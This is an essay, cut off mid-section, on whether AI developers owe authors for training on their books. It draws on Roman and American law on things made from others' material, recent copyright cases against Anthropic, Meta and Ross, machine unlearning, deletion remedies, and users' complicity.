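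You would lose the wine, but you could still recover the value of the grapes from a thief, plus a penalty of twice their value, or four times if someone had caught him in the act.

Extracting a book from a model is roughly like melting a cup to recover its silver. Extraction recovers *Harry Potter* from Llama 3.1 70B but not *Sandman Slim*. By Justinian's test, then, the model is a new thing as far as *Sandman Slim* is concerned, and Meta may keep it but owes the value of the material. Rowling has a better claim, though not to the whole model, because her position is like that of someone whose spoon is the only recoverable part of a cup made from a million people's silver. She can reasonably ask Meta to remove her novel or pay her for a licence.

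Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* says the court recognised that developers can't easily remove training data from a model, but still expected them to prevent further infringements. That seems fair, because a developer who can't undo a copy can still keep it from spreading. Filters can block the lyrics in the meantime, and the developer can license them or leave them out of the next model.

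American courts later added the condition that the maker must have acted in good faith. In Michigan, a man who thought he had permission cut down another man's trees, worth $25 where they stood, and made them into barrel hoops worth about $700. The state's supreme court held in 1871 that if he had acted in good faith, he could keep the hoops and pay for the timber. A New York court had ruled in 1850 against a distiller who knew that his corn belonged to someone else, and gave the whiskey to the corn's owner.

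Anthropic's use of pirate libraries resembles what the distiller did. But Anthropic had a serious argument that training on the books it bought and scanned was lawful, so if that training still wronged Bartz, the wrong was more like the one done by the man with the hoops.

The whiskey case also helps authors less than it seems to, because the corn was gone and only one person could own what had replaced it. Bartz still has her novel, and giving her the weights of Claude would give her the product of millions of other people's work. The distinction between keeping the thing and paying for the material does carry over from these cases. It favours the view that only a debt remains, except where a model has memorised a work, and it suggests that an honest maker owes something nearer to $25 than to $700.

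### The job interview

On one view, a developer commits a new wrong each day it profits without paying for its training data, whatever the model's weights contain. But earning revenue from a model isn't another act of training, even though the revenue comes partly from the training. Suppose your neighbour takes your van without asking, drives it to a job interview, and gets the job. They wouldn't have got there otherwise, so each month's salary is partly a result of the trip, but they don't take the van again each time they're paid.

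If each day's profit were a separate wrong, it would also be hard to say how the developer could ever put things right, since a payment made on Monday would not cover Tuesday's profit. Those who hold this view will answer that they object only to *unpaid* profit, so a fair payment would end the matter. But then the continuing wrong is the failure to pay rather than the profit itself.

That is a real wrong, and it can get worse with time. A novelist who needed a fee in 2022 to finish her next book isn't fully repaid by the same sum in 2030, and by then she may have given up writing. A developer that dismisses its training as long past while refusing to pay for it is doing something wrong today, and it should at least owe interest. If the debt is a share of the gains, later profits will also increase it. Still, this is a single growing debt, and the developer can settle it without changing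 or deleting the model's weights.

### The last waterhole

In a 1992 article, "Superseding Historic Injustice", the philosopher Jeremy Waldron argued that changed circumstances can supersede an injustice, which suggests that the debt itself could disappear. He was writing mainly about land that European settlers had taken from the Maori in New Zealand.

Waldron illustrates the idea with waterholes on a savanna. Each group has its own, and one group wrongly occupies another's. Then a drought dries up every waterhole except the occupied one. Its owners would now have to share it even if no one had invaded, because otherwise people would die of thirst. The invasion was unjust when it happened, but justice now requires the sharing it forced on the owners.

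*Douglas Sanderson's "Against Supercession"* (Turtle Talk, 2011) includes a critic's summary of Waldron's case, which adds two arguments. The first is that nobody can know how things would have gone without the injustice, so nobody can put the victims in the position they would have been in. The second is that entitlements fade over time as the reasons for them weaken.

These two arguments do little to help AI developers. Working out where a Maori family would otherwise be today means imagining a century and a half of other people's choices, whereas for Bartz it means imagining only a few years in which Anthropic asked for a licence, bought a copy or did without. The right price is uncertain, but that doesn't cancel the debt. Her entitlement hasn't faded either, because she still earns her living by writing and took her claim to court about three years after Anthropic's first download.

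The argument from changed circumstances is more serious, and it doesn't strictly require centuries to have passed. In *Settlement, Return, and the Supersession Thesis*, Waldron considers how it might apply to the Palestinian right of return and to Israeli settlements, both within living memory. Hundreds of millions of people now use AI models. A blind man may rely on one to read him his post, and a small clinic may have built its records around another. If a developer had to switch off its model, these people would suffer for something they didn't do.

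This is a good argument against demanding that developers delete their models, but a poor one against paying. Harrison (2021), in *Supersession, Reparations, and Restitution*, distinguishes restitution, the claim to get back what someone took, from reparation, the claim to have the wrong made good. Changed circumstances can override the claim to restitution but not, he thinks, the claim to reparation. The invaders at the waterhole may drink, but they should still apologise and mend the fence they broke. Similarly, the blind man's need for a chatbot doesn't require leaving Bartz unpaid.

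*Supersession-Proof Reparations* (2025) also defends redress against Waldron's thesis, and Sanderson replies that injustices against Indigenous people are still going on. Sanderson's reply fits AI less well, because people whose land was taken are still without it, whereas a novelist still has her book after a model is trained on it. In AI's case, the ongoing part of the wrong is the unpaid debt and, for a few authors, the memorised copy of their work.

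The cases also differ because the invaders didn't cause the drought, while developers caused people to depend on their models, partly by giving the models away. If dependence could cancel a debt, a developer could reduce what it owed by signing up more users.

### Does taking first pay?

Even someone who thinks only a debt is left should worry about its size. If finishing a model settles everything in the developer's favour, the next company has good reason to take whatever data it wants, finish quickly and apologise later.

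Owing the ordinary price afterwards doesn't remove the temptation. Suppose a licence for a novel costs $5,000, and a developer that takes the novel without asking has a one in two chance of ever having to pay. If it then pays only the licence fee, it can expect to pay

½ × $5,000 = $2,500

so taking is half the price of asking. To make the two equal, the payment afterwards would have to be $10,000. The Romans may have had something like this in mind when they made a thief pay a penalty as well as the value of the grapes.

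Anthropic's settlement over pirated copies came to less per book than HarperCollins was charging for a three-year licence. The two sums don't measure the same thing, but a finance director who compared them would be unlikely to conclude that asking permission is cheaper. Developers also benefit from being early. One that spends a year negotiating may lose customers to a competitor that didn't, and any fee the competitor pays later won't bring them back.

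This is a good argument for making developers who took data without asking pay more than those who asked, either through a surcharge or by handing over some of the profit. But it is about what the next developer will do, so it doesn't show that the wrong continues. Bartz's claim would be just as strong if nobody ever built another model.

It also applies more strongly to some developers than others. A surcharge is meant to deter people from doing what they know, or should know, to be wrong. Downloading a pirate library is a clear case. A developer that scraped open web pages in 2019, when hardly anyone had thought about the question, is more like the man with the barrel hoops. That developer may owe the ordinary price, but a penalty would deter only honest mistakes. Developers that do the same today have had plenty of warning.

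### What the next model inherits

The developer owes any debt for training data, because a model can't owe anything. The debt remains whether the model's weights are in use, in storage or deleted. If it belonged to the model, it would disappear when the developer retired the model, often before any court had reached a decision. Anthropic, for example, has replaced Claude 3.7 Sonnet several times since it came out in early 2025.

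It is less obvious whether a new model creates a new debt. Some new models start from old weights, as when Perplexity and Nvidia trained Meta's Llama models further. The new model can retain passages the old one memorised, so anyone who publishes it may be distributing parts of *Harry Potter* again. Other developers train from scratch on the same scraped text. If using the works this way creates a debt, these developers have their own.

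The hardest case is a model trained on what an older model wrote. Very little of the original text seems to survive in such a model. Microsoft trained Phi 4 partly on text generated by an OpenAI model, and not on whole copyrighted books. Cooper and colleagues tested it on Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power* and recovered only a few famous quotations, such as lines from the King James Bible and a Barack Obama speech. With long enough prompts, they recovered most of the book from Llama 3.1 70B. This is only one book, and nobody knows how much of it the OpenAI model had memorised, but the result suggests that a successor trained this way needn't contain the original works.

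A successor model can still benefit from the data used to train the original. Suppose a developer trains a model on a pirate library, has it write a billion pages of fiction, deletes both the library and the model, and trains a new model on those pages. If the new model carried no debt, every developer would do this, and the incentive problem would return and be worse. But if each generation created the whole debt again, Bartz would collect a full fee for the tenth model as well as the first, even though only the first was trained on her novel.

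How training a successor model affects the debt depends on what the developer is paying for. If it owes a fee for using the novel, it owes that fee once, whether or not it trains a successor. If it owes a share of its gains, it should also count gains from the successor, though the portion that can be credited to the novel will shrink as other data and other people's work contribute more.

A different company that buys the billion pages took nothing from Bartz and owes Bartz nothing, unless it knew where the pages came from and bought them to avoid paying authors. In that case Bartz has a complaint against it too, just as a farmer has one against a baker who buys flour from a miller he knows stole the grain.

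## What have courts and regulators required after a model was trained?

*Map of Copyright Litigation v. AI cos in United States* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026) counts 138 lawsuits that copyright owners had filed against AI companies in the United States by the end of August 2026. Most of them concern models that developers had already trained. A court can't undo the training, but it can order a developer to pay, order it to delete or change something, or find that it owes nothing. One American judge has approved a very large payment and another has sided with the developer, but by late 2026 none had ordered a company to delete a large language model for infringing copyright.

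### 482,460 books

In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled in Andrea Bartz's case that Anthropic could lawfully train on books but could not build a permanent library out of pirated ones. He called the training "quintessentially transformative", as Fortune (2025) reported, meaning that it used the books to make something with a new purpose. The authors had warned that Claude would fill the market with competing books. Alsup answered that teaching schoolchildren to write well would do the same, and that copyright doesn't protect authors from that kind of competition.

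Alsup was much less forgiving about piracy. Anthropic later bought print copies of many books it had downloaded, including *The Lost Night*. According to Publishers Weekly's *Federal Judge Rules AI Training Is Fair Use in Anthropic Copyright Case*, he thought buying the books later wouldn't absolve the company, though it might reduce the damages.

He sent the piracy claims to trial, where Anthropic stood to lose a great deal. American law lets the owner of a registered copyright ask for statutory damages, a sum per work that requires no proof of loss. A court must normally award at least $750, and for deliberate infringement it can award up to $150,000. For the books that ended up in the settlement, that comes to

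482,460 × $750 = $362 million

482,460 × $150,000 = $72 billion

Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, about four times the minimum statutory damages and 2 per cent of the maximum. Divided equally, that is $3,109 per title before lawyers' fees.

The official notice to authors, *Bartz et al v Anthropic PBC Notice*, lists which books qualified. Anthropic must have downloaded the book from Library Genesis or the Pirate Library Mirror; books it got only from Books3 didn't qualify. The book needed an ISBN or Amazon's equivalent, an ASIN. Its owner must have registered it with the US Copyright Office within five years of publication, and either before Anthropic downloaded it or within three months of publication.

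The timing rule follows from the law on statutory damages, which owners usually can't claim if they registered a work after the copying began. But it is a poor guide to who was wronged. Suppose Anthropic downloaded two novels on the same afternoon from the same pirate library, and only one had been registered in time. That novel's author and publisher share about $3,100, and the other novelist gets nothing. The lawyers drew up their list from about 7 million files, according to Anthropic Copyright Settlement's *Search Tips*. They removed duplicates and foreign editions, but many other books didn't qualify because their owners had registered them too late or not at all, according to Authors Guild's *Anthropic Settlement FAQ*. Currier (2026) reports in *Authors, publishers near final approval of $1.5 billion Anthropic copyright settlement* that one author also told the court that the list counted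 each registration as a single work even when it covered several books.

For ordinary trade books, the author and publisher each get half of the settlement payment unless they have agreed otherwise. Self-published authors keep all of it. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026) reports that many authors whose claims the administrators had flagged for a conflict found that their publishers were claiming money they had no right to.

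Alsup had worried that lawyers would see the deal "shoved down the throat of authors". His successor on the case, Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, approved it in July 2026 and overruled all 53 objections, as Pawlak (2026) reports in *Bartz v Anthropic Granted Final Approval by the Court*. She awarded the lawyers $101.6 million in fees, down from the $187.5 million they had requested, according to Daily Journal's *Anthropic settlement wins final approval* (2026). Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) lists several appeals that followed.

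In return, the owners gave up their claims over what Anthropic had done with the listed books until late August 2025, including training on them. They kept any claims over later conduct and over what Claude writes, so Bartz could sue again if Claude reproduced a chapter of *The Lost Night*. Anthropic also has to destroy the pirated files and the copies it made from them, once no court order requires it to keep them. It doesn't have to delete, retrain or alter any model, as one would expect after a ruling that only the library was unlawful.

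### Thirteen authors and Meta

Two days after Alsup's decision, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled on a very similar case in the same district. Thirteen authors, including the comedian Sarah Silverman and the novelist Richard Kadrey, had sued Meta for training its Llama models on their books, some of which it had downloaded from pirate libraries. Meta won, but Chhabria used much of his opinion to explain how other authors might win against Meta.

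The authors claimed two kinds of harm. They said Llama could reproduce their writing, but the experts in the case couldn't get it to produce more than 50 words from any of their books. They also said Meta had deprived them of licence fees. Chhabria thought this argument circular, because it assumed they were entitled to those fees, which was the question he had to decide.

Chhabria was much more impressed by a third kind of harm, market dilution, which the authors had barely mentioned. A model can produce so many romances and spy stories that people buy fewer by human writers, even if it copies no sentences from their books. Chhabria expected this argument to win many cases, and he thought training without permission would often be unlawful. But these authors had brought no evidence that market dilution had harmed them, so Meta was entitled to win. In the lecture slides *AI Copyright*, Contreras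 (2026) attributes the result to "poor lawyering". The ruling binds only the thirteen authors and leaves open their claim that Meta passed pirated copies on to other people while downloading them.

Chhabria rejected Alsup's comparison of training a model to teaching schoolchildren to write. I think Chhabria has the stronger argument, because one person with a model can produce several novels in a few days, while a class of thirty who learn to write well may produce a few novelists in twenty years. The same kind of difference in scale made it reasonable to require a licence for trawlers.

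Market dilution is an argument about displacement, but Kadrey couldn't sue over a model trained only on dead authors, however many readers he lost to it. Under Chhabria's theory, an author can complain because their work was copied, and the copying is unfair because it leads to lost sales. This leaves out the retired poet, who has no sales to lose. It may also do little for very famous novelists, whose readers want their books in particular.

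### A search engine for lawyers

The first American appeals court to consider AI training and fair use ruled on 29 September 2026. The case was about a much simpler tool than Claude or Llama, a search engine built by Ross Intelligence that answered lawyers' questions with passages from court opinions. Nobody owns the opinions, but Thomson Reuters owns the headnotes on its Westlaw service, which are its editors' short summaries of the points of law in each case.

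Judge Montgomery-Reeves's opinion in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (2026) describes how Ross used Westlaw's headnotes to train its software. Ross hired a contractor to write about 25,000 memos, each with a legal question and four to six passages from judicial opinions, labelled as great, good, topical or irrelevant answers. The software learned from these examples which passages answer which questions. To save effort, the memo writers turned thousands of headnotes into questions, and the "great" passage was usually the one Westlaw had already linked to that headnote. The trial judge found that Ross had infringed copyright in 2,243 headnotes.

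The appeal court agreed. It found the headnotes creative enough for copyright protection and held that Ross's use was not fair, because Ross had "aspired to be a direct competitor" and used them for much the same purpose as Westlaw. Although Ross's customers never saw a headnote, the court called the training "minimally transformative at best", as TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI ...* (2026) reports.

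Both sides of the wider dispute consider the ruling important. Madigan (2026), writing for the copyright owners' lobby, titled the piece *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. Authors Alliance, which supports broad fair use, says in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) that the court misapplied the rule that copyright can't protect wording when there are hardly any other ways to express the idea.

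The ruling is narrower than either reaction suggests. The court noted that Ross's tool was "not a generative AI" and wrote no new text, and it described the dispute as an ordinary copyright case. Ross copied from one competitor to take its customers, while Anthropic copied from millions of authors to make a product that most people use for something other than reading novels. The decision also binds federal trial courts only in Delaware, New Jersey, Pennsylvania and the Virgin Islands, while the largest cases are in California and New York. A New York court had planned to take up fair use in the main OpenAI cases in August, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *The Open Questions in US Generative AI Copyright Litigation* (2026), and was still receiving arguments in late October.

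Part of the appeal court's reasoning should still trouble developers. Eric Shoemaker defended training partly by arguing that the copies are an intermediate step that no audience sees. The court also treated training as an intermediate step, but it focused on the competing product that resulted.

Thomson Reuters sued in 2020, and Ross shut down the following year. Its model had no customers by the time the appeal court ruled, so no one had to consider how a judge ordering its withdrawal would affect them.

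### Plates, moulds and weights

Under section 503 of the US Copyright Act, a court that finds infringement may order the destruction "or other reasonable disposition" of unlawful copies. It may do the same with plates, moulds, master tapes and other articles that could be used to reproduce them. In its case against OpenAI, The New York Times has asked the court to order the destruction, under this section, of both the models and the training sets that contain its articles.

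A model could fall under this section in two ways. If the weights are themselves an unlawful copy, a court may order them destroyed, as it could a pirated book, but the London and Munich judges disagreed about whether weights are copies. A model might also count as something like a printing plate. That would fit Llama 3.1 70B and *Harry Potter*, since anyone with the right computer can use the model to reproduce most of the novel, but it wouldn't fit *Sandman Slim*. Neither argument works if the training was fair use, which is one reason Claude's weights were not at risk of destruction after Alsup's ruling.

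Judges also have to consider whether such an order would be sensible. In a 2006 patent case against eBay, the US Supreme Court held that a patent owner who wins isn't automatically entitled to an injunction. The owner must show that money wouldn't be enough, and the judge must weigh the hardship to each side and the public interest. Courts have applied the same test to copyright.

The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, has gone further than the copyright courts. Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, had promised to delete the pictures of people who closed their accounts but kept them, and it had used some customers' pictures to develop face recognition software. In 2021 the agency made it delete the pictures and the models and algorithms it had built with them. A year later the agency imposed a similar order on the company once called Weight Watchers, whose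 dieting app had collected information from children without their parents' permission. The agency reasoned that a company shouldn't keep the benefit of data it obtained illegally, which in these cases was the algorithms built with that data.

These orders show that a government can make a company give up a trained model. They are weaker evidence about models trained on novels, because both companies agreed to the terms instead of fighting them in court, the models were small and specialised, and the complaints were about broken promises and children's privacy. European privacy regulators have taken a similar view of personal data. In December 2024, their joint board said that a regulator could order the erasure of an unlawfully trained model, but only if milder measures wouldn't be enough and erasure was proportionate.

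### Making a model forget

A developer can remove a novel from a model by training a new model from scratch without it. For a large model, this can cost many millions of dollars, and the developer would have to do it again if another author complained. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to remove a single text from a finished model, an approach called machine unlearning.

The simplest method runs training backwards. In ordinary training, each step changes the weights in the direction that makes a passage more probable:

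new weights = old weights + η × ∇ log P(passage)

Here ∇ log P(passage) is the direction that raises the passage's probability fastest, and η is a small number that sets the length of the step. Unlearning changes the plus to a minus:

new weights = old weights − η × ∇ log P(passage)

After enough training steps, the model no longer recites the passage. But the same weights also hold grammar, facts and other people's books, so too many steps make the model write nonsense. Most methods therefore also train it on ordinary text to keep the rest intact.

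Making a trained model forget material can take little computation, but the forgetting can be shallow. In 2023 two Microsoft researchers, Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich, made a small Llama model largely forget *Harry Potter* in about one chip-hour, compared with the 184,000 chip-hours Meta had needed to train it. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested unlearning methods designed to preserve the rest of the model. On average, the models still retained 21 per cent of what they were supposed to forget. When the researchers compressed the models by rounding off their weights, which people often do to run them on cheaper computers, the figure rose to 83 per cent. The unlearning had changed the weights so little that rounding erased many of the changes.

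Those models were small, and newer methods may do better. They are still hard to check, because the result should be compared with a model trained without the book, and a developer that could afford to train that model wouldn't need unlearning. Even a perfect method would remove less than an author might hope. If Anthropic removed every page of *The Lost Night*, Claude could still describe the plot from what it learned from reviews.

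Unlearning is therefore a reasonable remedy for J. K. Rowling, whose complaint against Meta is partly that her novel can be recovered from its model. Bartz mainly objects that a company profited from her work and competes with her, and making Claude unlearn her novel would address neither objection.

### Who would lose by a deletion?

The people whose photographs Everalbum kept wanted their faces removed from the company's software. Deletion did that, which no payment could have done. Everalbum's customers could still store their pictures elsewhere.

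By comparison, an order to delete every model trained on *The Lost Night* would take away the models that the blind man and the clinic rely on. Authors would be divided, because some use the models and many would rather have money, which a company without a product may be unable to pay. Bartz would have one less competitor, but that model's customers would move to another company's model, trained on much the same books. Deleting a single developer's models therefore does little to reduce displacement.

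The threat of deletion would also give each author too much power. If any one of 482,460 owners could have Claude switched off, each could demand a large part of what Claude is worth, although each book contributed almost nothing by itself. In the eBay case, Justice Anthony Kennedy raised this worry about patents on small parts of a product. He thought money might be the better remedy where an injunction would mainly serve as a bargaining tool.

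A developer that knows no court will ever interfere with its model has less reason to ask permission. In some cases, deletion is plainly right. Suppose a company trains a model on one singer's recordings, without asking her, so that customers can make it sing like her. Her recordings make up nearly all of the training data, each new song harms her further, and deletion would take from customers only something they shouldn't have had. The case for deletion weakens as the claimant's share of the training data shrinks and the number of blameless people who depend on the model grows.

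Between these cases, a court could order the developer to withdraw a model within a year and train the replacement without the disputed material. Developers replace their models about that often anyway, so users would hardly notice. Suno, which makes a music generator, accepted similar terms when it settled with Warner Music in November 2025, agreeing to release new models trained under licence and then retire the old ones. Other record companies hadn't settled with Suno by August 2026, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World. A court order of this kind wouldn't affect weights that people have already downloaded, and it would need to stop the developer from training the replacement on the old model's output.

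This seems the most promising remedy for a developer that knowingly used pirated books. It denies the company lasting use of what it took and spares people who did nothing wrong. It doesn't compensate the authors for the years in between, so they would also need to be paid.

### Trained before the rules

Lawmakers have mostly written rules for future models. In October 2026, *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* reviewed 40 laws, judgments and policy documents, mainly from Europe and the United States. It found no generally applicable, binding way to get redress for training that developers had finished before the new rules on transparency, licensing and opt-outs took effect. One researcher coded all the documents, and another might have classified some passages differently, but either would be unlikely to miss a law that gave every author such a claim.

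The Anthropic settlement provides redress for past acts, but only to people with a listed book. An author it doesn't cover would have to sue, and to do that she would have to know what the developer used. In a survey for the British government, 63 per cent of artists weren't sure whether anyone had trained AI on their work.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with copyright law and to publish a summary of their training data. These duties already apply to models released on or after 2 August 2025. Developers of models released earlier have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, they needn't retrain these older models or make them unlearn anything where they can't correct past actions, provided that they disclose and justify this.

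An extra two years is a long time in this industry, and many of the models will have gone out of use by the deadline. A summary will still help an author discover that a developer used her work, but it won't provide any payment.

Even a regulator with real powers may achieve little after a model is trained. In 2024 the French competition authority fined Google €250 million for breaking promises to news publishers. One of its complaints was that Google had used their articles for its chatbot, Bard, without telling them, but its decision left the past training in place. Google offered publishers an opt-out but said that it was "only valid for the future", and that sites it had already used "cannot be removed from the corresponding models".

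In March 2026 the European Parliament called for immediate, fair and proportionate payment for past uses, but the resolution isn't binding and the Parliament can't make law by itself. The member who drafted the text suggested a flat fee of 5 to 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover. At Anthropic's recent rate of revenue, that would be $3.4 billion to $4.8 billion a year, more than twice what the company is paying the authors in Bartz's case.

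### "I'm much poorer for this settlement"

Judging by Veltman's report, Charles Graeber, who wrote *The Good Nurse* and sued Anthropic alongside Bartz, expects about $3,100 for each of his two books. He is proud that "a ragtag bunch of authors" held together against such a large company. But he turned down work to pursue the case, which took more than two years, and said he is "much poorer for this settlement."

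Bartz hopes the case will be the first of many steps. She hasn't changed her mind about training, and says people are using the algorithm "to essentially try to put us out of a job". Anthropic's deputy general counsel told NPR that training on books is fair use and that the company looks forward to closing the matter. After the 2025 ruling, the Authors Guild rejected the finding on training, but its chief executive said in NPR's *In a first-of-its-kind decision, an AI company wins a copyright infringement lawsuit* (2025) that the decision was "actually quite good" for authors because of the damages for piracy.

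A settlement is a promise to end a dispute, and people should keep such promises. If Bartz takes her share, she shouldn't demand a second payment for the same pirated copy, but her promise doesn't mean she thinks the sum was fair. Anthropic admitted no wrongdoing. A judge had already found the training lawful, so the authors probably gave up their claims over it for little or nothing extra.

Owners claimed payment for 440,490 of the 482,460 titles, according to AI Law Wiki's *Bartz v Anthropic PBC*, a remarkable share for a class action. Only 350 owners or groups of owners left the settlement. But for someone with one book, the alternative was to hire a lawyer and sue a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Those who stayed may have thought $3,100 was fair, or merely better than nothing, so the number of claims doesn't settle the matter either.

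The owners of roughly 40,000 titles neither filed a claim nor opted out, so they lost their right to sue. Authors object to a similar opt-out rule when developers scrape their websites. The court's version was fairer because administrators wrote to the owners they could find, explained the choice and gave them months to answer. Silence after that kind of notice is closer to consent, though an heir who never opened the letter has not forgiven anyone.

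The settlement also does not bind people whose books were not on the list. If Anthropic downloaded the work of the novelist in Lagos, who had no reason to register it with the US Copyright Office, she has received no payment and given up no claims, so the company still owes her whatever it owed her before the settlement.

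## Is it wrong to use a model whose training wronged people?

Suppose Anthropic never pays the novelist in Lagos. A student in Manchester, who has never heard of her and was still at school when the company downloaded the books, asks Claude to look for flaws in an essay on river pollution. If the company wronged the novelist, is the student also doing something wrong?

A common answer is that users share the blame, as in DataEthics.eu's *We are all complicit in digital theft of copyright*. Complicity means sharing responsibility for a wrong committed mainly by someone else, as a lookout does for a burglary. Bowman (2026), in *Against Vibes Part 2*, agrees that something about the current situation is ethically bad, but finds it hard to take seriously the usual arguments that people have a duty not to use these models, because the details turn out to be complicated.

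Anyone who thinks that training is like reading, and leaves no debt, will think there is no wrong for the student to be complicit in. But someone who thinks training left only a debt can still think it is wrong for a developer to refuse to pay it, and the student is giving that developer her business.

### Making a difference and taking part

The philosopher Karl de Fine Licht (2025), in *Rethinking the Ethics of GenAI in Higher Education*, separates two objections that people often confuse. The first is that using a model is wrong because it makes some harm worse. The second is that people should stay out of a wrongful practice even if doing so changes nothing.

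He asks whether a single university should ban generative AI or heavily restrict students' use of it. He discusses the low wages of workers who screen disturbing material for AI companies, the energy models consume, and students' privacy. He says the same reasoning extends to scraping, though he doesn't examine training data, and cites Goetze's paper on AI art in a note.

In reply to the first objection, de Fine Licht argues that developers build general-purpose models for everyone and have already trained them by the time a university decides whether to allow them. If one university banned them, the industry would carry on. He considers a counterargument from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a group of torturers each adding a tiny fraction of a victim's pain. No single torturer makes a noticeable difference, yet all of them act wrongly. De Fine Licht accepts that small contributions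 can matter, but thinks one university's contribution to a problem like climate change is effectively zero.

He argues that the second objection would rule out far too much. Computers contain minerals from mines that pollute rivers and exploit workers. A university that refused every product with a shameful history would have to give up its computers too, and could then barely teach or do research.

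This shows that a bad history doesn't always settle whether to use something, though it may still count. A vegetarian may take medicine in a gelatine capsule because she needs it and there is no other kind, and still object to eating steak. Universities can't run without computers, and nobody sells one with a spotless history, but universities did run without chatbots until late 2022. The case for refusing to use something is stronger when the need is small and there are alternatives, and the student's essay is closer to that situation than to the vegetarian's need for medicine.

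De Fine Licht's better argument against a university-wide ban is that many students would keep using chatbots in secret. The poorest would be least able to pay for versions that protect their privacy, and would get no guidance. That is a reason for the university not to police its students, but it doesn't settle what a student should choose for herself. Saying that the technology is here to stay doesn't help her decide either. As Times Higher Education's *AI is here to stay, so we may as well learn* points out, the fact that people will always be able to do something is no reason to do it.

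### "The model already exists"

The student can say that nothing she does will undo Claude's training. She is right about the model she is using, but developers use current income to train future models, often on the same kinds of data.

If she pays $20 a month, her share of Anthropic's revenue, at the recent rate of $68 billion a year, is

$240 ÷ $68,000,000,000 = about 3.5 billionths

A user who says that one subscription changes nothing is making the developer's argument about one book. Guilt is hard to feel over a share of 3.5 billionths, but a single novel's share of the training data is also measured in billionths, and that didn't cancel the debt to its author. If the argument fails for the developer, the user needs a different argument too.

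She could try to work out the chance that her money matters. The philosopher John Broome holds that an act can be morally significant if it raises the probability of harm, even when it usually makes no difference. Suppose a developer trains one extra model for every million new subscribers, and each extra model leaves $50 million owing to creators. A new subscriber then has a one in a million chance of being the one who tips the decision, and the expected harm is

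1/1,000,000 × $50,000,000 = $50

These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. De Fine Licht thinks powerful market forces would keep the industry going whatever one university did, which would bring the sum close to zero. Competition between developers may well have that effect for a while. But customers are a large part of those market forces, and investors would eventually leave if the customers did. The sum also depends on what the developer does next. If it starts buying licences, part of the student's $240 will go to authors.

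How she gets access to a model matters as well.

| | Paid subscription | Free account | Downloaded open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the developer money | Yes | Only through adverts, if there are any | No |
| Shows demand for the next model | Yes | Yes, by adding to the number of users | Slightly, by adding to the number of downloads |
| May give the developer new training data | Yes, depending on the terms and settings | Yes, depending on the terms and settings | No, if she runs it herself |
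| Gives the user a copy of any book the model has memorised | No | No | Yes |

The developer pays for the electricity free users consume, but they may subscribe later, and their numbers impress investors. Someone who runs downloaded weights on her own department's computers does the least to fund more training. The problem in the last row applies to her, though, because if she downloads Llama 3.1 70B, she also gets most of *Harry Potter*.

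De Fine Licht suggests that tools built on open-weight models are further removed from the original wrong, and that some theories of complicity count this distance in their favour. But distance alone is a poor excuse. The third person to buy a stolen bicycle is no more innocent than the second if both know it was stolen. Later buyers usually have a better excuse, but only because they know less and have less influence over the thief.

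"I'm only one user" is also a better excuse for the student than for her university. In *AI threatens universities’ ability to bolster democracy* (October 2025), Lindebaum and Islam noted that Oxford would give all its staff and students the education version of ChatGPT. A contract like that covers tens of thousands of people, and other universities may copy it. De Fine Licht concedes that what MIT or Harvard does might influence others, and that universities acting together could put real pressure on developers.

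Individuals can act together too. Cooper (2026), in *'QuitGPT' boycott could spark AI flashpoint as ethical use debate rages*, describes a campaign against ChatGPT that grew out of fears about autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Nobody has organised users on that scale over unpaid authors. In the LessWrong discussion *How should one feel morally about using chatbots*, a commenter who avoids ChatGPT responds to the argument that one more subscriber makes little difference by saying that, for a consumer, "that's all the leverage you have!" That is true, but a consumer with so little leverage has only a weak duty to act.

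### The neighbour's driveway

Even if the student's subscription changes nothing, she may still be gaining from a wrong. In *Benefiting from the Wrongdoing of Others*, Goodin and Barry (2014) consider people who benefit from a wrong without conspiring or colluding in it.

The best-known case comes from the philosopher Robert Fullinwider. Your neighbour pays a firm in advance to resurface his driveway. While you are on holiday, an enemy of his changes the instructions so that the workers resurface yours instead, then vanishes. Fullinwider thinks paying your neighbour would be kind but not obligatory, because you never chose the benefit.

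Butt, in *On Benefiting from Injustice*, thinks the example is persuasive only because it seems to offer a choice between paying for everything and paying for nothing. If the work cost £500 and you would have refused to buy it at that price, charging you the full amount would make you the victim. But if you would happily have paid £200, you can give your neighbour £200 and be no worse off than if nobody had touched the instructions. Butt thinks you should, because people undermine their own condemnation of an injustice if they refuse to help undo it because they benefited from it.

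Butt's argument doesn't depend on the victim being poor. But when the victim is in need, he thinks that having benefited from the wrong also helps decide who should help first. In another of his examples, four people farm separate plots on an island. One secretly tries to divert the underground river to water her own land but bungles it, so that a second farmer's harvest doubles and a third has nothing to eat. The fourth has the most food, because she works from dawn to dusk. Butt thinks the farmer with the lucky harvest should feed the hungry one, even though the hard worker has more to spare.

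Butt argues that beneficiaries never have to give up more than they gained, and that the wrongdoer should normally pay first. Anthropic should therefore compensate the novelist in Lagos before any of its customers have to. But once it is clear that nobody else will act, Butt says, a beneficiary who does nothing becomes a wrongdoer herself.

To apply this to the student, we need to know how much she gained from the wrong, and that is much less than the whole value of her chatbot. Butt would compare her position with one in which everybody had dealt with one another fairly. Suppose that in a fair world the developer would have paid creators $10 billion and recovered it from 100 million subscribers. Each would have paid

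$10,000,000,000 ÷ 100,000,000 = $100

more, spread over the life of the model. If the student would have paid that, she has gained $100 from the failure to pay creators. If she would have cancelled at the higher price, her gain is smaller, like yours from a driveway you would never have bought for £500. And if the developer would have offered free accounts anyway, a free user has gained nothing by this test.

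### Does merely benefiting really create a duty?

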